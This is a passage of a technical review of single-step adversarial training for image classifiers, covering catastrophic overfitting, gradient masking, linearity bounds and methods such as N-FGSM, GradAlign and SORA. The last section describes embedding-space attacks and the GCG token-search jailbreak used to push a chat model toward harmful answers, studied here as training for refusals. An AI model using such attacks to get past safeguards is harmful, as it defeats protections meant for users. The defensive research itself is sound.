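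Researchers also disagree about where in the network the change occurs. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) finds that the early layers distort sooner and more than the later ones. When He and colleagues removed the first-layer channel that contributed most to recognising FGSM images and then resumed training, the network soon regained robustness against PGD and kept it for some epochs before collapsing again. In Pan's run, by contrast, eight large weight tensors in the last two stages of the network accounted for 58% of the change. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the tensors to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with the original 40.9%.

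These results may conflict less than they seem to. The largest late layers of a ResNet-18 have more than a thousand times as many weights as its first layer, so they can dominate the total change even if a small early change has more effect on the output.

### Whether several steps give full protection

In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, a few attack steps were enough to avoid the collapse at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training with ten steps (PGD-10) also avoided it at 16/255, reaching 30.65% robust accuracy. But multi-step training can develop gradient masking too.

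In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using ten attack steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Runs that differed only in random seed could end very differently. The table shows one normal run and one unstable run.

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
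| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks more robust than the normal one under PGD-10, but under AutoAttack it has only half the normal network's accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also lowers its accuracy much more than PGD-10 does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

They counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. They varied $\beta$, the weight of the KL term. With a batch size of 256, all 10 runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, 7 of 10 at $\beta = 3$, and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only 1 of 18 runs across the three values of $\beta$ was unstable, which may be why Kim and colleagues saw no distortion when they trained with TRADES on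 that dataset. Distortion is also measured only along the FGSM direction, so it could miss masking in other directions.

The instability resembles catastrophic overfitting in several ways. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images better than clean ones. Some runs recovered without intervention, much as the FGSM network in the study by Kim and colleagues did for a time. In the worst case, robustness was almost entirely lost. With $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate that fell during training, accuracy averaged 28.80% under PGD-10 but 4.82% under AutoAttack.

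TRADES may be especially prone to this instability because its attack raises the same KL term that training lowers. When the instability began, the KL term's gradient spiked while the cross-entropy term's gradient stayed fairly steady. Li, Liang and colleagues didn't run the same test on PGD training with labels, so their results don't show that ten-step training in general is unstable.

Label-based PGD training can also collapse at larger budgets, as He and colleagues found with steps of 12/255 and a budget of 16/255. Each step covers three quarters of the budget, as in the one-dimensional example, where steps of 0.75 jump back and forth across the peak. In another test, they used seven PGD steps to choose a starting point and then took a full single step. The network sometimes regained its robustness but eventually collapsed permanently.

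Catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training therefore comes from too few attack steps, or more precisely from a step that is too long for the curvature of the loss. Adding short steps brings the attack closer to the peak of the loss and makes the collapse less likely. When the steps are too long, adding more of them may not help, but these experiments don't show that it makes the collapse worse. So this failure can't by itself explain why training with more attack steps would lower robustness. The TRADES results don't explain it either, because every run used ten steps and none tested whether more steps would make masking more common.

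## When one attack step works as well as many

A full-size attack step isn't too long if the loss is close to a linear function of the input within the budget, a property called local linearity. The first gradient then leads to nearly the worst perturbation, so further steps increase the loss very little.

### A bound on what extra attack steps can gain

Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the loss on one image after a perturbation $\delta$, and let $g$ be the gradient at the clean image. The linear approximation predicts a loss of $\ell(0)+g\cdot\delta$. Suppose the true loss never differs from this prediction by more than $R$ within the budget:

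$$|\ell(\delta)-\ell(0)-g\cdot\delta|\le R \quad\text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The FGSM perturbation makes $g\cdot\delta$ as large as the budget allows, namely $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. So no allowed perturbation has a loss above $\ell(0)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1+R$, and the FGSM perturbation has a loss of at least $\ell(0)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1-R$. Subtracting one from the other gives

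$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(\delta)-\ell(\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\le 2R$$

Extra attack steps can therefore raise the loss by at most $2R$, however many there are. If $R$ is 0.1 and the loss at the FGSM point is 0.4, the worst loss is at most 0.6. The true class then has a probability of at least about 0.55, so the network classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation.

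The bound is often pessimistic. In the one-dimensional example with a curvature of −4, $R$ is 2, so the bound permits a gain of 4, but the best perturbation beats the full step by only 1.125. Even on a strongly curved loss, FGSM finds the true maximum if no pixel's gradient changes sign anywhere in the budget, because the loss keeps rising as each pixel moves in FGSM's direction. Local linearity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for one step to work.

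For a smooth loss, the possible error $R$ grows roughly with the square of the budget $\varepsilon$, while the predicted rise in loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 therefore doubles the predicted rise and roughly quadruples the possible error.

The bound also applies only to a fixed network. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) extends it intuitively to training and suggests that FGSM training should produce robust networks if its attack is nearly as good as PGD. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the bound, because two perturbations with almost the same loss can lead to different weight updates, and $R$ has to stay small as the weights change.

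### Why adversarial training straightens the loss

Near a clean image, the loss that FGSM training lowers is approximately

$$\ell(\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\approx \ell(0)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,s^\top H s$$

where $s$ is the sign of the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. One way to lower this loss is to shrink the gradient, which flattens the loss around the image. A flat loss is also nearly linear. If $\|\nabla\ell\|_1$ is at most $G$ throughout the budget, neither the loss nor its linear prediction can move more than $\varepsilon G$ from the clean value, so $R$ is at most $2\varepsilon G$.

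Another way is to make $s^\top H s$ in the last term strongly negative, so that FGSM overshoots the peak of the loss. A multi-step attack with small steps can find that peak, and the next weight update lowers it. Nothing in single-step training reliably counters this curvature.

Gradient sizes in real networks fit this account. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured the average length of the input gradient across the test images. It grew by several orders of magnitude when FGSM training collapsed, with or without a random start, but stayed low in networks trained with ten-step PGD.

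Even multi-step training doesn't keep the loss perfectly linear. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-in-Batch*, attacked CIFAR-10 training images with a single-step attack and PGD-10 throughout training. The two attacks would succeed about equally often if the loss were linear, but PGD-10 became much more successful than the single-step attack as training went on, whether the network was trained with single-step attacks or with PGD-10.

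The architecture also affects the budget at which the loss bends. De Jorge and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older image classifier, with plain FGSM at 8/255, a budget at which their ResNet collapsed. VGG-16 reached 44.0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 44.3% when trained with their own method. At 10/255, its accuracy with plain FGSM fell to 0.07%.

### Random starts and larger noise

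The simplest remedy is to start the attack from a random point. RS-FGSM picks a point uniformly within the budget, takes one attack step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clips the result back into the budget. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this prevents the collapse at moderate budgets.

Clipping makes the attack weaker. From a uniform start, a pixel reaches the edge it is moving towards in 62.5% of cases, and on average it ends at about $0.86\varepsilon$ in the gradient's direction. On a perfectly linear loss, RS-FGSM would raise the loss only 86% as much as FGSM. In return, it measures the gradient at a different point each time and varies how far the pixels move.

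N-FGSM, the method from de Jorge and colleagues, draws noise $\eta$ from a range twice as wide as the budget and doesn't clip the result to the budget:

$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}[-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]$$

At a budget of 8/255, a pixel can change by as much as 24/255. The noise averages to zero, so the mean movement in the gradient's direction is still the full $\varepsilon$. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the image before the attack begins, so they see no reason to count it against the budget.

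Their tests suggest that the noise, rather than the larger perturbations, prevents the collapse. Without noise, robust accuracy was zero even with longer attack steps. With noise as wide as the budget, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD, but a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave zero. Longer steps needed more noise to avoid the collapse. Multiplying RS-FGSM perturbations by random factors between 0 and 1 also prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, even though it made the perturbations smaller.

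Noise doesn't prevent robust overfitting. When de Jorge and colleagues trained with N-FGSM on a long schedule, accuracy under PGD peaked at 48.48% and then fell gradually to 36.56% by the end of training.

### Penalizing changes in the gradient

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, acts on local linearity directly. It turns their measure of nonlinearity, which compares the gradients at the clean image and at a random point, into a penalty in the training loss:

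$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(0),\,\nabla_x\ell(\eta)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x\ell(\eta)$ is the gradient after adding random noise $\eta$. The penalty ignores changes in the gradient's length, which is reasonable because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Its drawback is the extra computation, since the weight update has to differentiate through gradients to lower the penalty. De Jorge and colleagues put the total at three times the computation of FGSM training.

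The GradAlign penalty can also help with more than one attack step. In a test at a perturbation budget of 12/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training averaged 14.30% robust accuracy, with a spread of 13.34 points between runs. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 31.26% and cut the spread to 0.24 points. Two steps alone were evidently too few to keep the loss close to linear at that budget.

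De Jorge and colleagues compared plain FGSM, GradAlign and N-FGSM under AutoAttack. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and averaged three runs.

| Budget in training and testing | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 78.99% | 79.09% | 78.99% |
| 4/255 | 65.99% | 65.65% | 66.06% |
| 6/255 | 54.00% | 53.99% | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 44.11% | 44.36% |
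| 10/255 | 0.00% | 35.72% | 36.73% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 28.66% | 30.45% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 18.40% | 19.00% |

At perturbation budgets up to 6/255, plain FGSM training gives as much robustness as the two more elaborate methods. Those methods add robustness only where plain FGSM fails, as one would expect if they mainly preserve a condition that already holds at small budgets.

RS-FGSM falls between them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 42.80% accuracy for it under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44.54% for GradAlign. In tests by Dong and colleagues, it collapsed at 10/255. Their N-FGSM result at 8/255 was almost 4 points above the figure in the table, so training settings can evidently matter more than the choice between GradAlign and N-FGSM.

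A further option is to change the loss in the weight update and leave the attack alone. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the fact that cross-entropy has limited curvature as a function of the logits. If $z$ and $z'$ are the logits for the clean and attacked image, and $p$ is the clean output, the loss on the attacked image is at most

$$L(z)+(z'-z)^\top(p-e_y)+\tfrac{1}{4}\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

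With two classes, clean logits of (2, 0) and attacked logits of (0, 1), the bound is 1.73 and the true loss is 1.31. Training on the bound penalizes any large change in the logits, including changes that barely affect the loss. You and Lee report that this training makes existing single-step methods more robust and their loss surfaces smoother. But the bound covers only the point the attack reaches, so a worse perturbation elsewhere in the budget can still produce a loss above it.

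### Changing the shape of the attack step

FGSM moves a pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ even if its gradient is tiny. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, one with a gradient of 1 and the rest with gradients of 0.01. By a linear estimate, moving only the first pixel raises the loss by $\varepsilon$, and moving all 100 raises it by $1.99\varepsilon$. But moving all 100 makes the perturbation ten times as long in Euclidean distance. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the error in the linear estimate is then 100 times as large.

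In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari start from the observation that, for small perturbations, the collapse occurs mainly when the budget limits each pixel separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and much less when it limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm). De Jorge and colleagues had also seen collapses under $\ell_2$ budgets, but usually at sizes well above those researchers normally test.

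Between these two norms lies a family of $\ell_p$ norms. For a given $p$, the step that raises a linear loss most moves each pixel in proportion to

$$\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

At $p=2$, the movement is proportional to the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and the step approaches FGSM's. Mehouachi and Jabari choose $p$ during training according to how concentrated the gradient is. One of their measures, the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, is large when many pixels contribute to the gradient and small when a few dominate. They report that this produces robust networks without added noise or penalty terms.

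### Adjusting the length of the attack step

SORA, the 2026 method from Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. At the start of the step, the slope in the attack direction is $\|g\|_1$. After a step of size $\alpha$, it is $s^\top g'$, where $g'$ is the new gradient. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-s^\top g'/\|g\|_1}$$

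In the one-dimensional example with a slope of 1 and a curvature of −4, a trial step of 0.1 lowers the slope to 0.6. The formula gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is where the loss peaks. If the slope stays the same or increases, there is no peak ahead, so SORA uses its largest permitted step.

This needs no extra gradient calculations. The attack already computes the gradient at the start, and the weight update can supply the gradient at the end by running its backward pass one layer further, to the input. Teymourian and colleagues keep a running average of the slope ratio and apply it to the next batch. They also replace $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, cap the step at twice the budget, and draw a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value of each pixel.

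On CIFAR-10, SORA stays at the cap after a few early batches. Its steps then average one budget, and the curvature estimate has almost no effect. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures and less difference between classes, the estimate changes the step throughout training. The results under AutoAttack at 8/255 differ sharply between methods:

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
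| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM's noise works well on CIFAR-10 but gives almost no protection on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the competing methods, but any settings that worked on PathMNIST made those methods much less robust on other datasets.

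Choosing the step size from the curvature seems essential to SORA on PathMNIST. Without it, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw for each colour value lowered the original accuracy by only 0.21 points, while clamping the step lowered it to 34.08%. These PGD-10 figures overstate robustness, since SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack is about 10 points lower.

Teymourian and colleagues also get an early warning from the cosine between the two gradients, which falls when the loss curves. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. That might leave enough time to shorten the attack steps or switch briefly to PGD.

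### Single-step and PGD training under equal conditions

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods in a shared codebase. For each dataset, they trained every method on the same network for 100 epochs, with heavily smoothed labels and no extra data. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and averaged the results of three runs.

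Three of the strongest single-step methods in the comparison add to the basic attack. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved from earlier attacks. NuAT penalizes differences between a network's outputs on nearby inputs. LIET removes label information during training to stop the network from relying on it.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 training time |
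| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 minutes |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 minutes |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 minutes |

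LIET comes within half a point of PGD on both CIFAR datasets and takes little more than a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, it is 0.11 points ahead, which is within the variation between runs. Simpler methods do less well. N-FGSM, for example, is 2.7 points behind PGD on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 behind on Tiny-ImageNet, but it trains more than three times as fast.

The comparison depends heavily on the version of PGD training. Pan and Yao also list a PGD run without averaged weights, which reached only 44.33% on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM appears 3.4 points better than multi-step training when compared with that run. The fair comparison is with the PGD run that uses weight averaging, since the single-step methods use it too. Pan and Yao don't say how many attack steps their PGD training takes.

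FGSM-PGI is also only loosely "single-step". It takes one new attack step per update but starts from the results of earlier steps, so an image's perturbation can draw on many gradients over the course of training. Storing those results takes memory, and on Tiny-ImageNet FGSM-PGI needs 18.57 GB, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET and 4.56 GB for PGD.

Some single-step methods are unreliable. NuAT is the best of them on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain FGSM on the other two datasets. ELLE, which penalizes departures from local linearity, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, about what two runs at 47% and one collapsed run would produce. The standard deviation was 5.33 points for RS-FGSM and 0.15 for PGD with averaged weights.

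GradAlign's training time becomes harder to justify on larger images. On Tiny-ImageNet, training with GradAlign took 10.0 hours and gave lower robust accuracy than PGD, which took 7.9 hours. N-FGSM took 2.3 hours.

### Where more attack steps still help

De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM with PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that PGD-10's lead grew with the perturbation budget. They suggest that several steps can search a large range of perturbations more thoroughly. However, PGD-2 training collapsed at large budgets where N-FGSM did not, so one step with strong noise can work better than two steps without it.

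Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a Wide ResNet-28-10. They tested with 50-step PGD, so their figures are probably higher than AutoAttack would give.

| Dataset and budget | N-FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-10's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.82% | 46.33% | 1.51 points |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 26.17% | 27.42% | 1.25 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 23.75% | 25.23% | 1.48 points |
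| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 12.81% | 13.75% | 0.94 points |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 71.17% | 73.44% | 2.27 points |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 42.03% | 51.64% | 9.61 points |

On SVHN, doubling the budget makes PGD-10's lead more than four times as large. On the CIFAR datasets, the lead shrinks slightly in percentage points but grows as a share of robust accuracy, which falls sharply. The budget at which extra attack steps are worthwhile therefore depends on the data.

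Choosing training examples more carefully can make up for some missing attack steps. Wu and colleagues attacked several copies of each image from different starting points and trained only on the attacks that succeeded. On SVHN at 8/255, this raised N-FGSM's accuracy to 55.37%, above ordinary PGD-10 training. The same method raised PGD-10's accuracy to 59.38%, so multi-step training still led by about 4 points when both used it.

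### Fine-tuning pretrained vision models

A network that is already robust starts with a fairly flat loss, so FGSM should be safer for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) tested this on two vision transformers, Swin and ViT, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned both on five smaller datasets with plain FGSM or seven-step PGD.

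Neither FGSM nor PGD training collapsed at 4/255 or 8/255. At 4/255, Swin models trained with FGSM were on average 0.39 points less accurate under PGD-10 than those trained with PGD. At 8/255, the average gap was 1.39 points for Swin and 1.85 points for ViT. FGSM training took a quarter of the time, for example 3.2 hours instead of 12.9 for Swin on the Caltech256 dataset of everyday objects.

AutoAttack gave similar results on the two datasets where Zhao and Bagchi used it. These are averages over four ways of fine-tuning:

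| Dataset and budget | PGD-7 | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Dogs, 4/255 | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Stanford Dogs, 8/255 | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Oxford Flowers, 4/255 | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Oxford Flowers, 8/255 | 41.5% | 41.1% |

Each test used 1,000 images, so differences this small could easily be noise. There is no sign that FGSM's results depend on gradient masking.

Neither of the usual remedies, GradAlign and a random start, improved on plain FGSM here. On Caltech256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and FGSM with GradAlign both averaged 53.68% accuracy under PGD-10, and FGSM with a random start averaged 53.28%. GradAlign also took 51% longer. It penalizes curvature in the loss, so it has little to correct when the loss is already close enough to linear.

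Larger perturbation budgets let us distinguish two reasons why a single attack step can fail. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while linear probing changes only the last layer and so has much less freedom to reshape the loss. The table shows how much lower the best accuracy under a PGD-10 attack was on Caltech256 when training used FGSM instead of PGD-7.

| Budget | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
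| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 8/255 | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 16/255 | 10.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 24/255 | Both attacks failed | 5.9 points |
| 32/255 | Not tested | 5.9 points |

Full fine-tuning with FGSM collapsed at a budget of 16/255. Linear probing never collapsed, but FGSM fell further behind PGD as the budget grew. Zhao and Bagchi found that the FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations also became less alike and that FGSM raised the loss less than PGD did. The $2R$ bound allows this kind of shortfall when the budget grows, even if training does nothing to exploit it.

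### One attack step for language models

Adversarial training can also teach chat models to refuse harmful requests when someone tries to bypass their safeguards. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues shift the embeddings of a harmful prompt to make a harmful answer more likely, then train the model to prefer a refusal. They normally use ten attack steps, which they say makes training take about ten times as long.

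A preliminary experiment on Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, replaced the ten attack steps with a single step as large as the budget. The trained model was then tested against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. The table also shows the change in score on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Prompts on which GCG succeeded | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
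| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 28 of 40 | – | – | – |
| Ten attack steps | 7 of 40 | −1.4 points | −2.6 points | −4.4 points |
| One attack step | 3 of 40 | −2.5 points | −4.6 points | −5.0 points |

Training with one attack step protected the model at least as well as training with ten, but reduced its general ability somewhat more. The difference in protection was only four prompts, too few to show that one step is better. The training attack did matter, since the same training without it left GCG's success rate almost unchanged.

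This is weaker evidence than the image results because it covers only one model and one test attack. That attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose its tokens, so gradient masking could make it fail. The $2R$ bound also doesn't directly apply, because GCG adds new tokens instead of shifting the existing embeddings within a budget. Even if one step finds nearly the worst embedding shift, the model may remain vulnerable to prompts outside that budget.
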